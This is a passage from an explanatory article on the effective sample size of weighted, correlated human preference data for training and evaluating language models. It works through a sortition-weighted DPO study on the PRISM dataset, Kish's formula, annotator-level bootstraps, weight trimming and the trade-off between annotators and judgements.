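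PRISM therefore contains scores, which Sana and colleagues converted into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The four answers in an opening turn give six pairs, and each later turn gives one. The 8,011 conversations have 27,172 turns in total, so they could give at most 67,227 pairs. Sana and colleagues obtained 57,750 from 1,394 annotators, or about 41 each. Tied scores and missing answers probably explain most of the difference.

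Later turns could supply at most 19,161 pairs, so at least two thirds of all pairs came from opening turns. The six pairs from an opening turn, like those from a ranking of four answers, count as only 3.6 independent comparisons if the answers are equally good.

### The lottery and the two schemes

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery among volunteers with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. Sana and colleagues treated PRISM's annotators as the volunteers and set quotas for seven traits, including religion, based on US census and survey figures. The share of the panel in each category had to be within a tenth of its target. The target for Christians was 63%, or about 91 of 145 seats, so a panel could have roughly 82 to 100 Christians.

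Many panels meet the quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm gives each of them a probability, chosen to maximize the lowest chance any annotator has of getting a seat. It then maximizes the second-lowest chance, and so on. Let π_i be annotator i's overall chance of a seat. Every panel has 145 members, so the π_i add up to 145.

Under the first scheme, Hard Panel, Sana and colleagues drew one panel from the lottery and trained only on its members' 5,737 pairs. Under the second, Soft Panel, they kept all 57,750 pairs and gave each annotator a total weight of π_i.

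The two schemes are closely related. Let L_i be the average loss over annotator i's pairs. The loss for a single panel is

L_panel = (1/145) × (the sum of L_i over the panel's members)

Annotator i is a member with probability π_i, so the average of this loss over all the panels that the lottery could draw is

(1/145) Σπ_i L_i = Σπ_i L_i / Σπ_i

This is the loss for the weighted scheme, so training on everyone with these weights minimises the average loss across the possible panels.

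Because L_i is an average, each of annotator i's N_i pairs has weight π_i/N_i. Without this division, participants who held longer conversations would count for more, even though the lottery gave them no extra chance of a seat.

### Why the weight is not the inverse

Survey organisations normally weight people by the inverse of their chance of selection, as in household surveys that interview one person per home. These surveys draw their sample from the population in a way that over-represents some people, and the weights correct for that.

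The sortition lottery draws a representative panel from an unrepresentative pool. People with a high chance of selection belong to groups underrepresented in the pool, so they need more weight. Weighting people by the inverse of that chance would give them less and make the pool even less representative.

Religion shows the size of the effect. PRISM's 487 Christians compete for about 91 seats, an average chance of 19%. Its 833 non-religious and agnostic participants compete for about 42 seats, based on Pew Research Center's figure of 29% for the religiously unaffiliated, so their average chance is 5%. (These counts include about 100 people who only filled in the survey.)

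| Weight for each person | Christians' share of the two groups' total weight |
|---|---|
| Equal | 37% |
| Chance of a seat | 68% |
| Inverse of that chance | 14% |
| US adults, for comparison | 68% |

### How many effective annotators?

Since each annotator's total weight is π_i, the effective number of annotators under the weighted scheme is

m_a = (Σπ_i)² / Σπ_i² = 145² / Σπ_i²

The paper's appendix on selection probabilities gives the sum of the chances but not the sum of their squares, so the exact figure is unknown. It does have a lower limit. No chance can exceed 1, so π_i² is never larger than π_i, and the sum of the squares is at most 145. Therefore

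m_a ≥ 145² / 145 = 145

The two sides are equal only if every chance is 0 or 1, meaning only one panel was possible. People who had supplied no pairs accounted for a small part of the total chance, and dropping them lowers the limit slightly.

The quota for Christians also sets an upper limit. They must have at least about 57% of the seats, and no more than 487 of the 1,394 annotators are Christian. The effective number is highest if everyone within each group has the same chance, which gives

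m_a ≤ 1 / (0.567²/487 + 0.433²/907) ≈ 1,150

Quotas for the other six traits can only reduce this. The true figure is therefore between 145 and 1,150, while the single panel has 145 equally weighted annotators.

For an average such as a win rate, the comparison does not depend on the exact figure. The lottery uses only the annotators' traits, so for any given set of judgements, the panel's win rate averaged over all possible draws is the weighted win rate. It follows that

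Var(win rate from one panel) = Var(weighted win rate) + variance from the draw

A single panel can never give a more precise win rate than the weighted scheme, and it can be much less precise than the whole dataset. With ρ_a = 0.1, the panel's 5,737 pairs are equivalent to at most about 1,180 independent judgements, compared with at most about 11,450 for all the pairs with equal weights. Correlations between pairs from the same turn would lower both figures.

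### Training and evaluation

Sana and colleagues started with Meta's Llama language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They chose versions that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, because that training would already have included human preferences. They then applied DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, but an answer's score depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. The weights multiply the loss as usual, but the study evaluates the language models' answers, not the accuracy of a reward model's scores.

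Besides the models for the two schemes, Sana and colleagues trained one on all the pairs without weights and another on a subset of 230 US participants. Kirk and colleagues had selected this subset to match the US census on age, ethnicity and gender, although it still contained too many white people. The fifth model was Llama without preference training.

Sana and colleagues evaluated the five models using 75 principles for AI behaviour from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In that project, 1,002 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, proposed principles and voted on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, or 3,000 in total, and all five models answered them. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst. It did this five times with the answers in different orders, producing 15,000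 rankings.

The table gives the results for the largest models. The last column shows how many of the other four models each one beat in a ranking, on average.

| Training data | Pairs | Annotators | Effective number of annotators | Models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 5,737 | 145 | 145 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 9,541 | 230 | At most 230 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 145 to 1,150 | 2.01 |
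| Everyone, unweighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | At most 1,394 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the single panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2% to 63.4%), while the weighted model beat it only 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. The weighted model's lead over the unweighted one grew with size, from 0.04 to 0.08 models beaten, while the single panel's lead stayed at about 0.5.

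The small gain from weighting may not be due to demographics alone. The weighted scheme also divides each annotator's weight by their number of pairs, unlike the unweighted training. A model trained with equal weight for every annotator would have separated the two effects, but the study did not include one.

### Why the single panel came first

If what holds for a win rate also holds approximately for a trained model, the single panel's lead cannot come from greater precision. It could come from chance in which participants were drawn. The paper describes only one panel, apparently used for all three model sizes, so the consistent order across sizes does not show that another panel would have done as well. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 PRISM participants gave noisy rankings of the dataset's 21 models, with no clear favourite among the top ten.

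The published intervals do not include this variation because they come from resampling the evaluation, not the annotators. The evaluation data are also correlated, since GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times. If the 15,000 rankings were independent, the margin of error for the 52.0% win rate would be 0.8 percentage points. Resampling whole questions gives the published margin of 1.4 points, which implies a design effect of about 3. The intervals for the average number of models beaten treat all the rankings as independent, so they are too narrow, but the single panel's lead is much too large for this to matter.

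Differences in training are another possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset. The panel's dataset is a tenth of that size, so its model was trained on each pair about 20 times. The parameters of the two models trained on small datasets changed more than those of the other models, and both ranked above the others. Sana and colleagues retrained these two with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed about as much as those of the other models. The order stayed the same, and the single panel's score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44, so the overall size of the parameter change is not the main explanation. Repetition could have played a part, because the retrained model was still trained on each of the panel's pairs about 12 times.

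The weights may also have had less effect than intended. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments with neural networks, removing data changed the predictions more reliably than weighting did. Sana and colleagues' weighted model ranked just above the unweighted one, which is consistent with the weights having little influence. But weights usually still matter after only two passes through the data. Unequal weights also make each update noisier, because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate a batch. Each batch contained about 33 pairs, which would be equivalent to only about 16 equally weighted pairs if the weights had a design effect of 2.

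Correlated pairs are a less likely explanation. All four training datasets include opening turns with several answers, and all have about 40 pairs per annotator. The correlations reduce the independent information in every dataset and give the panel no obvious advantage.

Sana and colleagues suggest that the panel beat the US subset because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of traits and treats people with the same traits equally. The lottery has both properties, but any one panel still leaves out most of the pool. The weighted scheme includes everyone in proportion to their chance of selection, so it should benefit from these properties more than a single panel does. A simpler explanation is that the panel had to match US adults on seven traits, while the subset was matched on three.

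It is also unclear how much the evaluation rewards resemblance to US adults. Huang, Liao and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups and, for each principle, multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. They included a principle only if the product was at least about 0.72. A principle with 90% and 85% agreement passes at 0.77, but one with 95% and 65% fails at 0.62. The list therefore leaves out most questions on which Americans disagree, where demographic weights should matter most. Much of what remains, such as being friendly and easy to understand, is close to general quality.

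Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US sample, and 27 came from the UK, which also suggests that the evaluation did not mainly measure how closely a model reflects American opinion. If it had, we might have expected the all-US subset to come first.

The rankings reflect GPT-5.2's judgments of how well the answers follow the principles. They do not measure how much a model would change if different annotators had taken part, which the effective sample size describes. To measure that, Sana and colleagues would have to draw many panels, train a model on each and compare the results. They would also have to retrain the weighted model on resampled annotators.

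A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds other panel sizes, other weighting functions and a second preference dataset. It describes the benefit of sortition as "dataset-dependent". The single panel is still best on PRISM, but the weighted scheme is more competitive when selecting a panel would discard a lot of higher-quality data.

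## Calculating, reporting and improving the effective sample size

Anyone with the selection chances from Sana and colleagues' lottery could compute the effective number of annotators in one line of code. The effective sample size is harder to compute, mainly because of the correlations.

### Recording the target and the weights

The developer should first write down whose preferences the target quantity describes, which answers it compares, and whether the conclusion should extend to annotators and vendors outside the dataset. In the running example, the last choice alone moves the effective sample size between 98 and 711.

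The next step is to record each judgement's final weight, which is the product of every multiplier applied to it. Gelman and Carlin (2000), in *Poststratification and weighting adjustments*, describe CBS News election polls in which each person's weight was the product of four factors. The final weights can be much more unequal than any one set of multipliers. Suppose a developer weights two datasets, of 9,000 and 1,000 judgements, to count equally, and also gives specialists, who supplied a fifth of each dataset, four times the weight of other annotators. The two design effects, 2.78 and 1.5625, multiply to 4.34.

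The record should also state how many judgements each filter removed and by what rule. Copies of the same judgement need merging into one row, with their weights added. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows the problem copies cause when the same formula is used in importance sampling, a simulation method that reweights random draws from one distribution to represent another. Programs often replace the weighted draws with a new set, picked from them in proportion to weight. All the weights are then equal, so the formula gives the full sample size even if every draw is a copy of the same one.

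The same thing can happen in a training file. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 rows with replacement from the running example, with specialists' judgements four times as likely to be drawn as the others, and then trains with equal weights. The formula gives 1,000 for the new file, but about 390 after the copies are merged. This is lower than the original 640 because the random draw omits some judgements and repeats others.

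### The calculation

The pseudocode below is for a weighted win rate:

```
each row: choice y (1 or 0), weight w, annotator, kind, vendor
delete rows with weight 0
merge copies of the same judgement and add their weights

kish(x) = sum(x)^2 / sum(x^2)
n_w = kish(weights of the judgements)
m_a = kish(total weight of each annotator)
m_g = kish(total weight of each vendor)

p = sum(w*y) / sum(w)
repeat 2,000 times:
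    draw 40 ordinary annotators and 10 specialists, with replacement
    take all judgements by each person, once for every time drawn
    compute p again and store it
n_boot = p*(1 - p) / variance(stored values)
```

With all ten specialists at one of five vendors, n_w is 640, m_a is 32 and m_g is 3.2.

To combine these three numbers, the developer needs the correlations for the outcome of interest. For a win rate, let e_i be the choice in judgement i minus the average choice for that kind of annotator, ordinary or specialist. Subtracting the overall average instead would count the planned difference between the two kinds as correlation. The developer can then estimate ρ_a by multiplying the two values of e for every pair of judgements by the same annotator, averaging the products and dividing by the variance of a single judgement.

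For the earlier annotator who picked the new assistant in 15 of 20 judgements, against an average of 12, the e values add up to 3 and their squares to 4.2. The products over all 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs therefore total 3² − 4.2 = 4.8, an average of 0.0126. Dividing by 0.24 gives 0.053. One person's figure means little, but the average over 50 people is informative. Pairs of colleagues give ρ_g in the same way. For a reward model, the pulls on the coefficient of interest replace e. The estimates then go into the formula from earlier:

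1/n_eff = (1 − ρ_a)/n_w + (ρ_a − ρ_g)/m_a + ρ_g/m_g

### Checking the formula with a bootstrap

The last part of the pseudocode is a bootstrap. It treats the annotators in the data as a stand-in for the population, draws many new sets of annotators from them, and measures how much the result varies. Like the cluster-robust variance, it takes the correlation from the data, so it needs no value for ρ_a.

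Each draw must be a whole annotator. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a paper on language models that behave badly after narrow training, explains that resampling correlated rows one at a time understates the variance, just as an ordinary test on those rows does. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) measures the difference for a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 1,200 comparisons between research proposals by four AI models. The comparisons came in 200 sets of six that shared the same proposals. Resampling whole sets gave confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, which corresponds to design effects of 1.24 to 1.61. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

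If the bootstrap and the formula disagree, one of the formula's assumptions has probably failed. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compares the two when estimating how often a score falls below a cutoff, using samples of about 1,000 sentences from 946 documents. For three cutoffs, the formula predicted effective sample sizes of 311, 497 and 575, and resampling whole documents gave similar values of roughly 320, 480 and 625. But a second standard estimate of the correlation, from an analysis of variance, was 0.063 at the middle cutoff, which would give an effective sample size of only about 385 in Kish's formula. The two estimates of the correlation weight documents of different sizes differently, so they differ when the correlation varies between documents.

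For a reward model, the developer has to refit the model on each resample and record the predicted score difference for a chosen pair of answers. Refitting takes little compute for a logistic regression but a lot for a large network. With 20 retrained models, the estimated variance has a standard error of about a third of its value, which is precise enough to distinguish a design effect of 1.5 from one of 10.

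### Why a handful of groups is not enough

Resampling annotators doesn't properly measure the correlation between annotators at the same vendor. In the running example it would give an effective sample size of roughly 250 instead of 98, because the specialists in every resample come from the same vendor. Resampling vendors would in principle fix this, but five vendors are too few.

With five vendors, about a third of the resamples (0.8⁵) would leave out the specialists' vendor, and with it every specialist. Others would include that vendor two or three times, so the win rate would vary mainly with the number of specialists in each resample. Even with five similar vendors, the bootstrap would understate the variance by about a fifth, because resampling m clusters gives only (m − 1)/m of the true variance on average. With 50 annotators as the clusters, the shortfall is 2%.

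The estimate of ρ_g is no better. If vendors' true win rates are normally distributed and the developer knows all five exactly, the 95% interval for the variance between vendors still runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. For 50 annotators, the same calculation gives 0.70 to 1.55. In Zipf and Valliant's example from NHANES, the American health survey, which has two clusters in each of its 15 strata, estimates of the correlation for body mass index range from −0.011 to 0.105, and two of the strata are largely responsible for an overall design effect of 6.8.

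Developers can measure how uncertain the design effect is. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects by resampling whole subjects and re-estimating the correlation each time. With about 860 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.001 gives a design effect of 1.86, so small errors in the correlation change the design effect substantially. According to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), the reliability of these methods depends heavily on how much cluster sizes vary, as well as on the number of clusters.

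A simpler check is to leave out one vendor at a time and see how much the result changes, which MacKinnon and colleagues recommend for finding influential clusters. If ordinary annotators pick the new assistant 60% of the time and specialists 45%, leaving out the specialists' vendor moves the win rate from 52.5% to 60%. MacKinnon and colleagues also warn against ignoring correlation at the higher level because a test finds none, since the test can miss it.

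Sometimes the best option is to make a narrower claim. In *DiRAFT* (2026), a study of synthetic financial transcripts, two people judged every pair. The paper reports an interval that applies only to those two annotators and states that the interval does not estimate variation among annotators in general.

### When annotator identities are missing

Without annotator IDs, the developer can still report n_w, but should describe it as the effective sample size under the assumption that judgements are independent. The developer should also report a range of assumed correlations alongside it, as in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

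That range is much more informative when the number of annotators is known. If 20 of the 115 annotators in the released Anthropic data did 80% of the work in equal shares and the other 95 split the rest equally, the effective number of annotators would be 31. For conclusions about similar annotators in general, the effective sample size would then be about 310 with ρ_a = 0.1 and 1,500 with ρ_a = 0.02, compared with 169,352 from the weights alone.

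The most cautious assumption is that all judgements by one person are identical, so that ρ_a is 1 and the effective sample size equals the effective number of annotators. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes a similar approach for one set of results, because the researchers had not kept records of individual answers. It calculates the interval as if there were 52 observations, the number of prompts, instead of 670 answers, which makes the interval more than three times as wide. In the running example, the cautious assumption would give an effective sample size of 32, which is far too low if ρ_a is really 0.1 but does not overstate the precision.

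### Why there is no universal cut-off

One could set a minimum for n_eff/n and reject any weights that fall below it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 as a "diagnostic threshold" for this ratio. The paper studies whether language models' confidence matches their accuracy, and reweights one model's answers so that its share of correct ones matches another's. In 115 of its 120 comparisons, Kish's formula gives a ratio of at least 0.5. The median is 0.897 and the minimum is 0.144.

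A threshold like this can help identify weights that need a closer look, but 0.5 has no special significance in the formula. The ratio is also a poor guide to precision without the sample size. In the largest of Yang and colleagues' datasets, which has 2,841 questions, a ratio of 0.144 would leave an effective sample size of 409, still more than the 198 questions in their smallest dataset.

For preference data, a cut-off can also favour the wrong weights. The running example passes with a ratio of 0.64, although correlations reduce the true ratio to about 0.1. In the earlier case where one annotator supplied 510 of 1,000 judgements, weighting judgements equally gives a ratio of 1 but a true effective sample size of 36. Weighting annotators equally raises the true effective sample size to 266, yet the ratio of 0.51 barely passes. If the developer is interested only in specialists' preferences,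 the right weights fail the cut-off because their ratio is 0.2.

Elvira and colleagues point out that weights that suit one estimate can be disastrous for another, so no cut-off based on weights alone can work for both. A developer should decide how large an error is acceptable, or how small a difference the data must detect, and calculate the effective sample size needed.

### How many judgements small margins require

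*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, by Wilson Lee, does this for comparisons between two AI models. Let δ be the preference margin, the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Near 50%, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.5/√n. The usual 5% significance test requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have a 90% chance of getting one, the true margin must be 1.28 standard errors larger still, or 3.24 in total. Setting δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n gives

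n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of judgements. This n assumes independent, equally weighted judgements, so it is the effective sample size the developer needs. Multiplying by the design effect gives the actual number. The table uses the running example's weights and 20 judgements per annotator:

| True win rate | n_eff needed | Judgements, allowing for weights | Judgements, allowing for weights and ρ_a = 0.1 | Fewest vendors if ρ_g = 0.02 |
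|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 263 | 410 | 1,190 | 6 |
| 55% | 1,051 | 1,640 | 4,760 | 22 |
| 52% | 6,570 | 10,300 | 29,800 | 132 |
| 51% | 26,300 | 41,000 | 119,000 | 526 |

The fourth column assumes the developer recruits more annotators. If the same 50 annotators made the extra judgements, the design effect would rise with each one. The last column applies the feasibility test for equally weighted vendors, which is the hardest requirement to meet. With the five vendors in the running example, the effective sample size cannot exceed 160, so the developer could not reliably detect even a 60% win rate among annotators at vendors in general.

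Small margins are common enough to matter. Lee examined 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 judgements on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers. The median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 judgements to detect. But six pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and detecting these takes a median of 506 judgements. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts, three of 15 pairs had margins this small, and they needed a median of 1,878.

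Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. For example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies that about 731 are needed. That figure is very rough, because the 95% interval for the pilot's win rate runs from 42% to 70%. It is safer to plan for the smallest margin that would affect the developer's decision.

Lee also checked whether correlation could explain why small differences are hard to detect. Allowing for correlation between judgements on the same prompt barely changed the standard errors. However, Chatbot Arena's visitors rarely submit the same prompt, so nearly every prompt had only one judgement. The check also could not detect correlation between judgements by the same person.

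### Trimming large weights

If the effective sample size is too small, the easiest remedy is to cap the largest weights. Kalton and colleagues suggest this, or merging the groups used to calculate the weights, when adjustments for nonresponse substantially reduce precision. Capping introduces bias, because the capped judgements no longer have the share of weight that the target quantity requires.

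Trimming works best when a few judgements have extreme weights. Suppose 990 judgements have weight 1 and ten have weight 50. The effective sample size is 85, and the ten judgements carry 34% of the weight. Capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size to 597 and cuts their share to 9%. If the judgements are independent and the win rate is about 60%, trimming reduces the total error unless the win rate among the people who made those ten judgements differs from everyone else's by more than 20 percentage points.

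In the running example, trimming the specialists' weight from 4 to 2 would raise the effective sample size, n_w, from 640 to 900, but it would make the estimate less accurate if the developer wants both groups to count equally. With win rates of 60% for ordinary annotators and 45% for specialists, the estimate would move from 52.5% to 55%, and its typical error would rise from 1.9 to 3.0 percentage points.

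Gelman and Carlin say weighting should correct the sample without making the weights "so variable as to lead to an unstable estimate", but admit that it isn't easy to say how much weighting is enough. In 1988, some polls by ABC News and the Washington Post adjusted only for sex, with weights of 1.04 for men and 0.96 for women. CBS News and the New York Times also adjusted for household size, phone lines, ethnicity, age and education, but the pollsters' estimates were similar. Developers should fix any cap on the weights before anyone looks at the results, because otherwise the weights will depend on the judgements.

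Gelman and Carlin's alternative keeps each group's full share of the weight and uses a statistical model to stabilise the group averages. The model pulls a small group's average towards the value predicted from similar groups, much as Raj shrinks each annotator's estimates towards the overall average. This also adds bias if the small group really is different.

### More annotators or more judgements?

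Buying more judgements from the same people is usually cheaper than recruiting new ones, but each extra judgement adds less information. The best balance depends on the costs. Suppose each annotator costs C_a to recruit and train, and each judgement costs C_j. If A annotators supply b judgements each, then

total cost = A(C_a + bC_j)

variance = σ²[1 + (b − 1)ρ] / (Ab)

Multiplying the two removes A, so the best b is the same for any budget:

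cost × variance = σ²[C_a(1 − ρ)/b + C_j ρ b + C_a ρ + C_j(1 − ρ)]

Only the first two terms depend on b. The first falls as b grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

b = √[(C_a/C_j)(1 − ρ)/ρ]

If an annotator costs $40, a judgement costs $1 and ρ is 0.1, b is √(40 × 9), or 19. A weight that is the same for all of an annotator's judgements multiplies the variance for every b, so it doesn't change this result. The running example's 20 judgements per annotator is therefore almost ideal at these prices, and its total cost is $3,000. The next table shows what the same budget would buy with equal weights:

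| Judgements per annotator | Annotators | Total judgements | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 5 | 67 | 333 | 238 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 316 |
| 19 | 51 | 966 | 345 |
| 40 | 38 | 1,500 | 306 |
| 100 | 21 | 2,143 | 197 |

Any value from 10 to 40 gives a result within about 11% of the best, so a rough value of ρ is good enough for planning. Kalton and colleagues use the same formula for surveys and call its cost model oversimplified but still useful.

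Online recruitment favours fewer judgements per participant. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) studied which questions call for a subjective answer and paid participants $4 each to judge ten questions. They recruited 86 people, excluded six who failed an attention check, and kept 800 judgements. If $1 of each payment covered the training and the check, and each judgement cost 30 cents, the best number of judgements per participant with ρ = 0.1 would be five or six.

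Collecting too few judgements per person can cause problems. A developer needs more than one per person to estimate ρ_a, and methods that estimate each judge's reliability need even more. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that spreading comparisons over more judges could make the ranking worse when the total number of comparisons was small, but improved it when there were many.

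### Spreading work across groups

The formula for b ignores vendors. In the running example, differences between vendors account for most of the variance, so where the annotators work matters more than how many judgements each supplies. The table compares ways to spend another $3,000 with two ways to rearrange the original 1,000 judgements, again with ρ_a = 0.1 and ρ_g = 0.02:

| Change to the running example | n_eff |
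|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| 60 more judgements from each of the 50 annotators | 110 |
| 50 more annotators at the same five vendors | 122 |
| 50 more annotators at five new vendors | 197 |
| No new judgements, but two specialists at each of the five vendors | 126 |
| No new judgements, but ten vendors with one specialist and four others each | 169 |

Moving specialists so that each vendor employs two improves precision more than doubling the number of annotators at the original vendors does. It also helps to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of one vendor's instructions. However, the prices leave out the cost of finding a vendor, agreeing a contract and checking its work, which could easily exceed the $3,000 spent on judgements. Some vendors may also have no suitable specialists.
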